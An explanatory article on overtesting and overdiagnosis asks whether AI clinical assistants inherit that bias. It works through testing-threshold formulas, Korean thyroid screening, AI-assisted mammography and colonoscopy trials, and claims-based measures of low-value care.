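# Do AI clinical assistants inherit medicine's bias toward more testing?

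## When a medical test helps the patient and when it is too much

Health systems deliver a good deal of low-value care, which means services that give a particular kind of patient little or no benefit, or more harm than benefit. They also fail to test some people who need it. Clinical assistants are AI systems that advise clinicians or patients on tests, treatment or referral. Most run on a large language model, a program that learned to write from an enormous amount of existing text. Much of the medical text records what doctors already do, so an assistant could pick up their ordering habits along with their knowledge. It could also lean toward more care because of its deployer (the clinic, company or insurer that puts it into use and sets its instructions), since some deployers earn more when patients get more care. Checking for either bias requires a standard for how much testing is too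 much.

### From a sore back to an operation

A woman of 45 goes to her doctor after ten days of low back pain. She has none of the warning signs that clinicians call red flags, such as a history of cancer, fever, serious injury or weakness in the legs. The pain will probably fade within weeks, and the major guidelines advise against a scan at this stage. But she is worried, and the doctor orders magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of her lower spine.

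The radiologist reports a bulging disc and some disc degeneration. Both findings are real but explain little about her pain. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* cites a review of people without any pain, in which 30% of 20-year-olds and 84% of 80-year-olds had disc bulges, while 37% and 96% had degeneration. Bulges are more common in younger adults with back pain than in those without it, so a bulge is some evidence, but the scan can't show whether this one is causing her pain. The doctor now has a visible abnormality to cite, though, and refers her to a surgeon, who offers an injection and later an operation.

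The scan also showed part of her left kidney, where the radiologist saw a small mass. Lumbar scans often show things outside the spine, and according to *Prevalence and Reporting Rates of Extraspinal Findings*, only some of these matter clinically. She had a second scan and then surgery, and the mass was cancer. She will tell her friends that a sore back saved her life, which is possible but unlikely. In *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*, the radiologist Davenport (2026) writes that aggressive treatment of small kidney masses does not help most people, even though many of the masses are cancers.

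She is invented, but the first steps of her story are common. Kara, Turgut and Kızılay (2026), in *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests*, reviewed 147 consecutive scans for low back pain at a hospital in Antalya, Türkiye. Only eight patients had a red flag or a neurological warning sign. By rules drawn from the American College of Radiology's guidance, 97 of the requests were inappropriate, yet fifteen of those 97 patients went on to have an operation or an injection. The guideline may have denied these fifteen a scan they needed, or the scan may have led them into needless procedures. The data can't show which, and Kara and colleagues warn against treating a change in management as a benefit. Every study of overuse has this difficulty somewhere in its reference standard, which is whatever it treats as the right answer, such as a guideline, a panel's vote or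 what the treating physician ordered.

*Observational Study of the Downstream Consequences of Inappropriate MRI* (Jacobs, Jarvik and colleagues, 2020) found that early scans for back pain were followed by more treatment and slightly worse pain. The study compared episodes of back pain without red flags among 405,965 US veterans. Back surgery followed 1.48% of episodes with an MRI in the first six weeks, compared with 0.12% of the others. Opioid prescriptions were also more frequent (35.1% against 28.6%), and the last recorded pain score was slightly higher (3.99 against 3.87). Doctors scan the patients who worry them, so part of the twelvefold gap in surgery is probably because the scanned patients were worse off from the start in ways the records did not capture.

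The same doubt applies to the 9 to 14 extra days off work reported in *The association between early MRI and length of disability* (Shraim, Shraim and colleagues, 2021). All three estimates behind that range come from a single set of US workers' compensation claims. An older meta-analysis cited in the paper provides a better argument against the scan. It found that lumbar imaging did not improve clinical outcomes in acute back pain when there were no signs of serious disease.

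### Names for what happened to her

Whether a service is low-value care depends on the patient who receives it. The scan was low-value care for this woman, but it would be good medicine for a man with a history of cancer and a leg that is growing weaker.

The scan led to a care cascade, the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one result sets off. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings*, a survey of 991 US internists, gives the example of an odd electrocardiogram that leads to a stress test and then to a catheter in the heart, which finds no disease. Most of the internists had seen cascades that found nothing important and still did harm. Their recollections are weak evidence of how often this happens, and some cascades find an early cancer that would otherwise have killed the patient.

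If the kidney cancer would have caused no trouble for the rest of her life, she is a case of overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the patient. People often confuse this with a false positive. Had the radiologist mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour, a sharper scan or a biopsy could have exposed the error. With overdiagnosis, the pathologist is right that the patient has cancer, and no further test will show that the diagnosis was useless. Doctors cannot tell an overdiagnosed condition from a dangerous one at early diagnosis, as *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains, so they manage both alike. Hofmann (2017), in *On the Social Construction of Overdiagnosis*, says the core of the problem is that nobody can observe overdiagnosis in an individual patient. Researchers can detect it only by comparing whole populations.

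Overtreatment is treatment whose expected harm to the patient exceeds its expected benefit. An operation on an overdiagnosed cancer can only harm the patient, but whether it was overtreatment depends on the odds of harm and benefit when they consented. Overtreatment can also happen without overdiagnosis. For example, chronic back pain is a real condition, but UK guidelines recommend against offering spinal fusion for it, according to *An observational cohort study of factors associated with patients’ reports*.

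Whether a test helps the patient or is too much doesn't depend on its price, because an expensive scan can be well worth it for the right patient and a cheap blood test can lead to a harmful cascade of follow-up tests and treatments. Bills can also rise with no change in care through coding intensity, which is how severe or complex a clinic says its patients' conditions are when it bills for them.

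An assistant makes an overuse error when it recommends a test or treatment that the patient should not have, and an underuse error when it fails to recommend one that the patient should have. A system that never suggested a scan would never overuse scans, but it would miss every spinal tumour. Patients worry about missed diagnoses but know much less about the consequences of overdiagnosis, according to *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*.

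The woman might describe her back to a chatbot before she sees anyone, or her doctor might consult an assistant while deciding on the scan. She might also get all her advice from an assistant, through a service in which no physician reviews each exchange. The deployer and the law determine how much authority the assistant has. Usually it only suggests, and a person with the authority to order tests decides. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), for example, a language model helps to pick the next test, and the clinician reviews the choice and carries it out. A suggestion still puts pressure on doctors, because a doctor who ignores it may have to explain why if the patient turns out to be ill.

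### The testing threshold

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer formalized how to decide whether to test a patient. A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient alone, treat at once, or test first and use the result to decide whether to treat. The best choice depends on how likely the disease is.

Call that probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, H the harm of treating someone who does not, and T the harm that the test itself does to anyone who takes it. All three share one unit, and the choice of unit makes no difference to the answer. Two further numbers describe the test. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of sick people in whom it comes back positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of healthy people in whom it comes back negative. Counting from zero for leaving the patient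 alone, the other two options are worth on average:

- Treat at once: p·B − (1 − p)·H
- Test, and treat if positive: p·Se·B − (1 − p)·(1 − Sp)·H − T

In the second line the test earns Se·B from the sick, loses H on each healthy person with a false positive, and costs everyone T. Testing beats doing nothing when that line is above zero. Gathering the terms in p on one side gives the testing threshold, the probability of disease below which a test does the patient more harm than good:

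p > ((1 − Sp)·H + T) / ((1 − Sp)·H + Se·B)

At the other end, the disease may be so likely that a negative result would mostly be wrong. Setting the two lines equal to each other gives the upper threshold, above which one treats without testing:

p = (Sp·H − T) / (Sp·H + (1 − Se)·B)

*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) reaches the same expressions by counting losses instead of gains. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) also gives them, but its version of the test term T adds the test's monetary cost to its medical harm. The two are worth keeping separate because including the insurer's costs in T means the threshold no longer reflects only the patient's interests.

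Suppose treating a sick patient gains 100 units, treating a healthy one loses 10, and the test itself loses half a unit. Suppose also that the test is right nine times in ten for both sick and healthy patients. The lower threshold is then 1.5/91, or about 1.6%, and the upper one is 8.5/19, or about 45%.

If 1,000 people are tested and 1% of them are sick, the test finds nine of the ten sick people, for a gain of 900 units. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people, whose needless treatment subtracts 990 units, and the testing itself subtracts another 500. Overall, testing leaves the group 590 units worse off. If 5% were sick, it would leave the group 3,050 units better off.

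Serious spinal disease accounts for fewer than 1% of back-pain cases in primary care, according to Aldera, Alturkistany and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline*, and the risk should be lower still for someone without red flags. Nobody measured the values of 100, 10 and one half for back pain, so the 1.6% threshold can't settle whether she should have a scan. The example does show that a 90% accurate test can still be the wrong choice for a patient with a 1% chance of having a disease, even when missing the disease is ten times worse than treating it by mistake.

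A test is useful only if some result would change what happens next. With the base numbers and no test available, treatment is the better choice once the probability of disease exceeds H/(H + B), about 9%. A test result that leaves the probability on the same side of that threshold doesn't change the decision. A volume from the National Academies Press describes a patient with angina whose chance of coronary disease is already 0.90. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 0.98, and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Many physicians would treat either way, so the test is hardly worth doing for diagnosis.

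Using the threshold also means judging an order by what the doctor knew beforehand, which avoids the mistake of counting normal results as overuse. At a 5% chance of disease, the base numbers favour testing even though 86% of the tests will come back negative. *How Much Overtesting Is Needed to Safely Exclude a Diagnosis?* (Sikkens, Beekman and colleagues, 2016) calculates the share of negative tests needed for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Doctors first screen for it with a scoring rule and a blood test, then send patients who remain under suspicion for a CT scan. To keep missed clots to 1% of the patients cleared at the first step, at least 67% of the CT scans have to be negative. A hospital with a far lower share of negative scans would appear to avoid overuse but would be missing clots.

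An assistant can follow a sensible-looking testing rule that leaves all this out. The system that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues built picks the test likely to shift its estimate most for the cost, and its rule for when to stop is centred on a probability of 0.5. At that point a diagnosis becomes more likely than not, but this has no connection to the point where treatment becomes worthwhile. Under the base numbers, a patient at 5% should have the test, yet the stopping rule can, depending on its settings, treat the diagnosis as settled. A patient at 60% should go straight to treatment, but the same rule can call for another test. This design choice can therefore lead to too little testing as well as too much, even with no financial motive or bad habits to copy.

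### Two patients with the same back

B and H depend on what each patient values. For example, finding and treating a disease might be worth 200 units to a patient who dreads a missed disease, while a needless operation might count as 40 units of harm to a patient who dreads surgery.

| Patient | B | H | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 10 | 1.6% | 45% |
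| Dreads missed disease | 200 | 10 | 0.8% | 29% |
| Dreads surgery | 100 | 40 | 4.8% | 77% |

At a 1% chance of disease, only the patient who dreads a missed disease should have the test. At 3%, the man who dreads surgery should still decline it. At 50%, he is the only one of the three who should have it, because the others would do better to start treatment. His fear would also lower B, since sick people undergo the surgery too, and that would push his thresholds even higher. These patients would have to get different advice about the same back problem under a patient-welfare objective, a stated goal that scores recommendations by their expected effect on the patient in the patient's own terms.

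Prostate biopsy shows how much the choice of values can matter. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) considered a 66-year-old man with a raised blood marker and an abnormal examination, for whom surgery might cut the risk of death by as much as ten percentage points. When they counted only deaths from surgery as harm, the testing threshold was near zero, so even the slightest suspicion of cancer would justify a biopsy. When they instead counted erectile dysfunction, which follows 37% of operations, the threshold rose to 21%. The 21% figure assumes that erectile dysfunction is as bad as death. Few men would agree, so most real thresholds probably lie between the two.

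The testing threshold also depends on how sick the patient is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study that asked clinicians about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied a testing threshold of 8.2% for a stable hospital patient and 0.08% for an unstable one, a hundredfold difference for the same test.

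The review also shows that doctors sometimes lean toward doing too little. Based on its benefits and harms, treatment for lung tuberculosis becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease reaches about 2 to 3%, but most clinicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that this is partly because clinicians would regret a death caused by their own treatment more than a death from untreated disease. An AI assistant that copied these clinicians would inherit their tendency to undertreat.

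Another problem with taking the patient's values as given is that she may not know how testing can harm her. Someone who dreads missed disease and has never heard of overdiagnosis is considering only the risk of testing too little. Her threshold for testing is still her own, but it might change after five minutes of honest explanation, and an assistant that only asks "how worried are you?" will record the uninformed threshold.

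### What the formula leaves out

In the simple version, T is the harm of the test itself, which for an MRI is close to nothing (some noise and an hour of the patient's time). This leaves out the cascade of follow-up that an irrelevant finding can set off. Suppose one scan in ten turns up such a finding, and following it up does the patient 20 units of harm on average. T then rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the testing threshold more than doubles, from 1.6% to 3.8%. Davenport likewise argues that the harm often comes from what people do about a finding of unknown significance, and only seldom from the test. A complete T would also subtract the benefit of the occasional lucky find, but hardly anyone knows the size of this benefit or of the cascade's harm for a given test.

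Overdiagnosis does more damage, because the formula counts its harm as a benefit. Everyone who has the disease is included in p, and the formula assigns the benefit B to each case the test detects. An overdiagnosed patient has the disease by any pathologist's standard but gets only the harm H from treatment. If half of the detected cases are overdiagnosed, the average gain from treating a true positive falls from 100 to 45, and the threshold rises from 1.6% to 3.6%. Without a correction, more overdiagnosis makes the test look better, because the harmless cases raise p and count as successes.

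B may also vary with the probability of disease, p. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the classic case, in which the value of each outcome is independent of p, from one in which the value changes with p. For example, disease found in people with few signs of it may well be milder than disease found in people who looked ill. The gain from treatment would then be smaller where p is low and the decision is close.

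Reassurance lowers the threshold for testing. A normal scan can let a frightened person sleep, which is a benefit even when treatment doesn't change. If reassurance were worth half a unit on average, it would cancel T and the threshold would drop to 1.1%. At one and a half units, the threshold would reach zero, and everybody with a sore back should have a scan. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the size of this benefit, and for back pain the evidence is mixed. The trials that Aldera and colleagues considered found that imaging improved some pain and mental-health scores but also led people to use more health care. A scan will reassure some patients, but others will be told they have "disc degeneration".

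These corrections change the numbers but not the purpose of the threshold. We can then ask whether a clinical assistant recommends more or less testing than the patient's own threshold warrants and, if more, why. It may have misjudged how likely the disease is. It may have learned from records full of defensive medicine, which is care that clinicians order mainly to protect themselves from complaints or lawsuits. Or its deployer may have built it to generate supplier-induced demand, which is care that a provider recommends for its own gain and that a fully informed patient would decline.

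## Measuring overdiagnosis in populations, with and without AI detection

Setting a good testing threshold requires an accurate estimate of how many detected cases are harmless, and doctors can't get that estimate from individual patients. If a surgeon removes a small tumour and the patient is well twenty years later, her medical record looks the same whether the operation saved her life or the tumour would never have grown. Even if a patient refuses treatment, doctors can't be sure her tumour is harmless while she is alive, because a tumour that hasn't grown for ten years can grow in the eleventh.

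### Inferring it from groups

The simplest evidence of overdiagnosis comes from comparing diagnoses with deaths. If diagnoses climb after a new test spreads while deaths stay level, the test is probably finding harmless disease. The disease could instead have become more common while treatment improved just enough to keep deaths level. That is possible when diagnoses rise modestly, but hard to believe when they rise tenfold. Late-stage disease provides another check, since a test that catches dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to find late.

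Autopsies show how common harmless disease is. In 2015, Bell and colleagues pooled autopsy studies of men who had died of other causes, and estimated that 5% of those under 30 and 59% of those over 79 had prostate cancer. In a Finnish series from 1985, pathologists found small thyroid cancers in 36 of 101 bodies. Dissection finds more than any scan can, so these figures show how much overdiagnosis is possible but give little indication of how much has occurred.

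Randomised trials give the most direct estimate of overdiagnosis. Researchers offer screening to one of two groups for some years, stop, and keep counting cancers in both. They have to keep counting because of lead time, which is how much earlier screening finds a cancer that would have caused symptoms anyway.

In a hypothetical group, 100 cancers cause symptoms each year, all of them dangerous, and a perfect scan can detect each one up to three years before symptoms. The first annual round of screening finds 300 cancers, and each later round finds 100. After five years, the screened group has 700 diagnoses and an identical unscreened group has 500. A researcher who stopped counting then would report 200 overdiagnosed cancers, but the true number is zero. If screening also stops then, the screened group has no new cases for two years while the unscreened group catches up, and after seven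 years both have 700.

If each round also picks up 20 harmless cancers, the screened group ends with 800 diagnoses against the control group's 700. The extra 100, which never go away, are the overdiagnosis. Many trials can't measure it because their organisers invited the control group for screening at the end. This was fair to the participants, but it meant the control group had overdiagnosed cancers too.

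Where there is no suitable trial, researchers build models based on assumptions about how fast tumours grow, how many never progress and when people die of other causes. They adjust these assumptions until the simulated diagnoses match those in a cancer registry, but quite different assumptions can fit the same registry.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999 that did not cover the thyroid. But clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck, and *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* notes that women often had one when they came for breast screening. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) used the national registry to show that yearly diagnoses, adjusted for age, rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012.

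| Period | New thyroid cancers | Patients who soon had surgery | Anaplastic cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 11,023 | 9,783 | 127 |
| 2002–2004 | 23,409 | 21,396 | 117 |
| 2005–2007 | 50,248 | 46,310 | 124 |
| 2008–2010 | 96,615 | 87,055 | 190 |
| 2011–2013 | 128,909 | 116,556 | 181 |
| 2014–2016 | 82,464 | 71,874 | 197 |

Papillary cancer, the type that autopsies often find, made up nearly all of the increase. The age-adjusted rate of anaplastic cancer, a rare and usually fatal type, did not change significantly in either sex.

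Deaths hardly changed either. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*, counted between 300 and 400 a year from 2006 to 2015, while the rate of diagnosis more than doubled and then nearly halved. Between 2012 and 2014, 26% of the richest fifth of adults reported a thyroid check in the previous two years, compared with 12% of the poorest fifth. The richest had far more diagnoses in 2012 (148 per 100,000 against 85), but the poorest died of thyroid cancer slightly more often. Screening may explain some of that gap by preventing deaths among the rich. But richer Koreans also had both fewer diagnoses of lung cancer and stroke and fewer deaths from them. Thyroid cancer was the only one of the three for which the rich had more diagnoses but fewer deaths, which is what one would expect if many of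 their cancers were harmless.

The operations did lasting damage. Most patients need thyroid hormone for life after surgery. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Korean patients in which 11% had underactive parathyroid glands, a condition that disturbs the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Kang and colleagues counted 7,694 people with such complications in 2013.

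Diagnoses began to fall after 2012, by about 12% a year in men and 16% in women. The fall started before doctors publicly attacked thyroid screening in 2014, though people often credit them for it. In 2010, the Korean Thyroid Association had advised against needle biopsies of some nodules, and the share of adults who reported thyroid checks was still rising in the 2012–2014 survey. So the early drop probably came from fewer biopsies, with less scanning contributing later. If so, changing what doctors do about a finding can prevent overdiagnosis even while the scans continue.

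It is fair to ask whether the retreat led to more deaths. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed 434,228 patients in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. There were 0.76 thyroid cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors are now overlooking high-risk patients.

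But their rate measures deaths among diagnosed patients, so it rises when doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, even if the same people die. Diagnoses fell by about 45%, which alone would multiply the death rate by 1.8, but the observed rise was 3.6-fold. Short follow-up may explain some of the rest, because the 2018 patients were followed for at most two years and the most lethal thyroid cancers kill quickly. Neither problem affects deaths in the whole population, which earlier studies cited by Kim and colleagues found kept falling into the late 2010s. That is fairly reassuring, but most thyroid cancer is slow, so harm from missed cases could take longer to appear.

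Overdiagnosis may not explain the whole rise in thyroid cancer. Oh and colleagues found that deaths had been falling since the early 2000s and cancers with distant spread since 2010, which is consistent with some benefit from early detection. *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, cites studies that found more tumours over 4 cm as well as more small ones, and better scanning of small lumps doesn't easily explain the increase in large tumours. Still, *Global thyroid cancer incidence trend and age-period-cohort model analysis* cites an estimate that 90% of new cases in South Korea were overdiagnosed, compared with 70% in the United States and about half in Japan and England.

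The retreat was also only partial. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports 35,440 new thyroid cancers in 2023, ten times the 1999 number and well above the mid-2010s low.

### Breast and prostate cancer

Breast and prostate screening are harder to judge because they do prevent some deaths. An independent UK panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot reviewed the breast screening trials in 2012. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents 43 deaths from breast cancer and leads to 129 overdiagnoses, or three for each death prevented. Many women, but not all, would accept that tradeoff if somebody explained it.

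Estimates of the overdiagnosed share range from a few percent to about half, partly because researchers divide the excess cancers by different totals. The UK panel relied on three trials that had not screened their control groups at the end. It calculated that the excess was 19% of the cancers diagnosed during screening, but 11% of those diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of follow-up. In the imaginary trial above, the 100 extra cancers are 14% of the unscreened group's total after seven years and 6% after seventeen.

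Researchers also disagree about what would have happened without screening. Bleyer and Welch compared US breast cancer rates before and after mammography became common, and concluded in 2012 that 31% of the cancers diagnosed in 2008 were overdiagnosed. Their method assumes that the true rate of disease had barely risen in three decades. If hormone use, obesity or later childbearing had pushed it up faster, some of the cancers they counted as overdiagnosed came from a real rise in disease. Ryser and colleagues instead modelled screening every two years from age 50 to 74, and estimated in 2022 that 15% of the cancers found by screening were overdiagnosed. Estimates also vary with the ages covered and whether they include in-situ cancers, which are abnormal cells that have not spread out of the milk duct and may never do so.

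Much of the disagreement about prostate cancer overdiagnosis comes from the models used to estimate it. In 2009, Draisma and colleagues fitted three models to US registry data and estimated that 23% to 42% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, depending on the model. The benefit of screening is better established. In a European trial with 23 years of follow-up, published in 2025, men invited for blood tests had 13% fewer deaths from prostate cancer. Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited, or one for every 12 extra men diagnosed.

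The harm from those 12 diagnoses depends on what doctors do next. A man with a low-risk cancer can choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour and operate only if it grows or changes. He still has the worry and the repeated biopsies, but he may avoid the incontinence and impotence that surgery can cause. Overdiagnosis estimates don't account for these differences in treatment, so the same 42% could mean much more harm in a clinic that operates on everyone.

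### What AI finds on a mammogram

AI detection could improve or worsen the trade-off, depending on which additional cancers it finds. The best evidence is a Swedish trial, MASAI, which assigned about 106,000 women to mammography with or without AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

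Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12% as an established reduction. The trial set out to test whether AI is much worse than a second radiologist, and it shows that this is unlikely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers,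 cuts workload* reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44%.

The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. An overdiagnosed cancer never causes symptoms, so it can add to the cancers found at screening but hardly ever to the interval cancers. A program would therefore raise its sensitivity even if the only extra cancers it found were harmless.

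In an earlier report from the trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) counted 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more, while the interval rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, the other 65 or so would have been found at a later screening, caused symptoms some years later, or never caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many belong to each group.

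Radiologists using AI found 68 in-situ cancers, about 50% more than the 45 found without it. Yet Gommers and colleagues saw no gain in sensitivity for in-situ cancer. In-situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so very few appear between screening rounds, and measured sensitivity is high however many the radiologists find. The grade of these cancers matters more than their number, because high-grade ones are more likely to become invasive and low-grade ones are the most likely to be overdiagnosed.

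Screening also found more invasive cancers in the AI group, 270 compared with 217 in the control group, and the additional ones were mostly small. If those were dangerous cancers caught early, the AI group should later have fewer large ones. Among interval cancers, 38 in the AI group were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. The difference is in that direction, but Gommers and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively.

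Longer follow-up would help most. If AI mainly brings diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening rounds, and the two groups' totals should converge. If the totals stay apart, the gap is overdiagnosis. This works only if both groups get the same kind of screening afterwards, and it measures only the overdiagnosis that AI adds, since both groups had mammograms. Fewer deaths would be the most convincing result, but with so few additional cancers, even a trial this large would be unlikely to show it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), breast radiologist Miranda Gómez views the trial favourably but notes that it tested one AI system in one country.

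### What AI finds in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Doctors care most about adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer but usually don't. In *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. The share of patients found to have advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The share found to have polyps with no potential to become cancer rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, and removing those polyps doesn't benefit the patient.

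None of the trials measured cancer or death, so the guideline panels turned to a model. For every 10,000 patients over ten years, it predicts:

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 |

At face value, about 58 more people need follow-up for each cancer prevented. The follow-up estimate is much more certain than the cancer estimate, which ranges from 35 fewer cases to 17 more. The model also bases its link between adenomas and cancer on an observational study of doctors with different adenoma detection rates. Doctors with high rates may be more careful in other ways, such as removing polyps completely. If the extra adenomas found with the software are mostly tiny, the model probably overestimates its benefit.

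In 2025, three panels reviewed largely the same evidence on computer-aided detection in colonoscopy and reached different conclusions. The BMJ's panel, in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), suggested against routine use. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy suggested using it, by 13 votes to six. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. The BMJ and European panels both called their advice weak, and they disagreed mostly about how patients would weigh a small chance of avoiding cancer against more colonoscopies and more worry. An assistant that cited only one of these guidelines would pass on that panel's guess about the patient's values.

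In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), NICE, England's guideline body, allows the National Health Service to use six products while researchers gather more evidence. This does not cover patients with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk.

A newer trial suggests that AI detection adds little when doctors already find many adenomas. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people examined by such doctors. The software significantly raised detection only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had had a positive stool test. The additional adenomas in this subgroup were mostly tiny, but they still led to more intensive follow-up under US guidelines. Some of that burden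 comes from the guidelines themselves, which base the date of the next colonoscopy partly on the number of polyps. A panel could change the guidelines without any change to the software.

### When the right diagnosis is the wrong lesson

Detection programs usually learn from images labelled with a pathologist's diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 training mammograms include ten cancers, six dangerous and four harmless. One program finds all six dangerous cancers and none of the harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 60%. Another finds five of the dangerous cancers and all four harmless ones, for a sensitivity of 90%. Training would favour the second program, even though it misses a dangerous cancer and leads to unnecessary treatment for four other women.

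Most faulty training labels are mistakes that a more careful expert could correct, but these ones are accurate.

A language model can also learn a bias toward screening from medical records. Korean hospital records from 2012 would show thyroid cancer as ten times more common than in 1999, with about nine in ten patients having surgery and excellent survival. Even if every record were correct, together they would make a neck scan look like a good idea for almost anyone.

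Labelling cases by how patients fared later only partly solves this. If the label is death from cancer, a dangerous tumour that surgery cured looks the same as one that was never dangerous. Patients under active surveillance are more informative because their tumours can still be watched, but doctors choose these patients because their tumours are low-risk. Developers could also give more credit for finding high-grade cancers than low-grade ones, which would help where grade predicts the outcome reasonably well.

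Population estimates of overdiagnosis can correct the average value of a detection. In the threshold example, which uses invented numbers, treating a dangerous case gains 100 units and treating a harmless one loses 10. If 15% of detected cancers are overdiagnosed, finding and treating one gains 83.5 units on average. At 42%, the top of the range for prostate cancer, the average gain is about 54 units. At the 90% estimated for thyroid cancer in South Korea, it is one unit, before subtracting any harm from the scans and biopsies used to find the cancer.

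## Measuring low-value care and what the Choosing Wisely campaign changed

Much low-value care consists of ordinary scans, blood tests and prescriptions, and researchers won't run a trial with twenty years of follow-up for each one. They usually measure it from insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. A claim has a code for the service and one or more codes for the diagnosis, and the insurer knows the patient's age and sex. Claims don't include what the patient described, what the doctor found on examination or how likely the disease seemed beforehand.

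### Turning advice into a rule on codes

In *Measuring Health Care Quality and Value*, Schwartz (2015) wrote rules for identifying 26 low-value services and applied them to the 2009 claims of 1.36 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Each rule had a broad and a narrow version. For back pain, the broad rule counts any back imaging billed with a diagnosis of low back pain. The narrow rule counts imaging only in the first six weeks after the first such diagnosis, and only if the claim lists nothing that might justify a scan, such as cancer, injury, fever, weight loss or neurological impairment.

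Both rules misclassify some scans. A scan is justified for a man whose back pain has lasted four months and whose leg is growing weaker, but the broad rule counts it as waste if his doctor bills only for "low back pain." The narrow rule classifies that scan correctly, but only because of its date, and it would miss a pointless scan in the eighth week. It also counts a justified early scan as waste if the doctor noticed a red flag but never coded it.

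| Service | Broad rule, per 100 patients | Narrow rule, per 100 patients | Broad rule, cost | Narrow rule, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging for back pain | 12.4 | 4.5 | $226 million | $82 million |
| Bowel cancer screening in old age | 7.7 | 0.9 | $573 million | $7 million |
| Stress tests for stable heart disease | 7.8 | 0.8 | $2,065 million | $212 million |
| Stents or angioplasty for stable heart disease | 0.8 | 0.1 | $2,810 million | $212 million |
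| All 26 services | 80.4 | 33.4 | $8.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

Under the broad rules, 42% of patients received at least one low-value service that year, and these services accounted for 2.7% of Medicare's spending on hospital and medical services. Under the narrow rules, the figures were 25% and 0.6%. About two-thirds of the difference in spending comes from the two heart measures. Their narrow versions count only patients who have had a heart attack, because doctors sometimes record chest pain as angina when the heart is healthy. This restriction excludes some false positives, but probably also a great many needless procedures. Stents may also relieve chest pain in stable disease, and claims don't show how much pain the patient had.

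Reviewers can check such rules against the full medical record. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* cites a 2019 comparison in which similar rules had a median sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 88%. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scans are needless. Rules that accurate would flag 240 of them plus 84 needed scans. The total of 324 is close to the actual 300, even though about a quarter of the flags are wrong. If only 100 scans were needless, the rules would flag 188, more than half of them wrongly. A rule can therefore be accurate enough to compare two large groups of patients but still misjudge a particular doctor, or an AI assistant audited from claims.

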